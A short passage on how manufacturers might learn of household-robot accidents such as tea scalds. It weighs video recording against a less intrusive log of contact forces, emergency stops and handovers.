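Homes have no employer to file a report, so if a household robot scalds someone with tea, the manufacturer may hear about it only if the owner complains. The robot could record every contact and emergency stop, but many owners would reasonably object to sending the manufacturer video of their kitchen. A log of contact forces, stops and completed handovers would be less intrusive and would at least let the manufacturer calculate how often something goes wrong.
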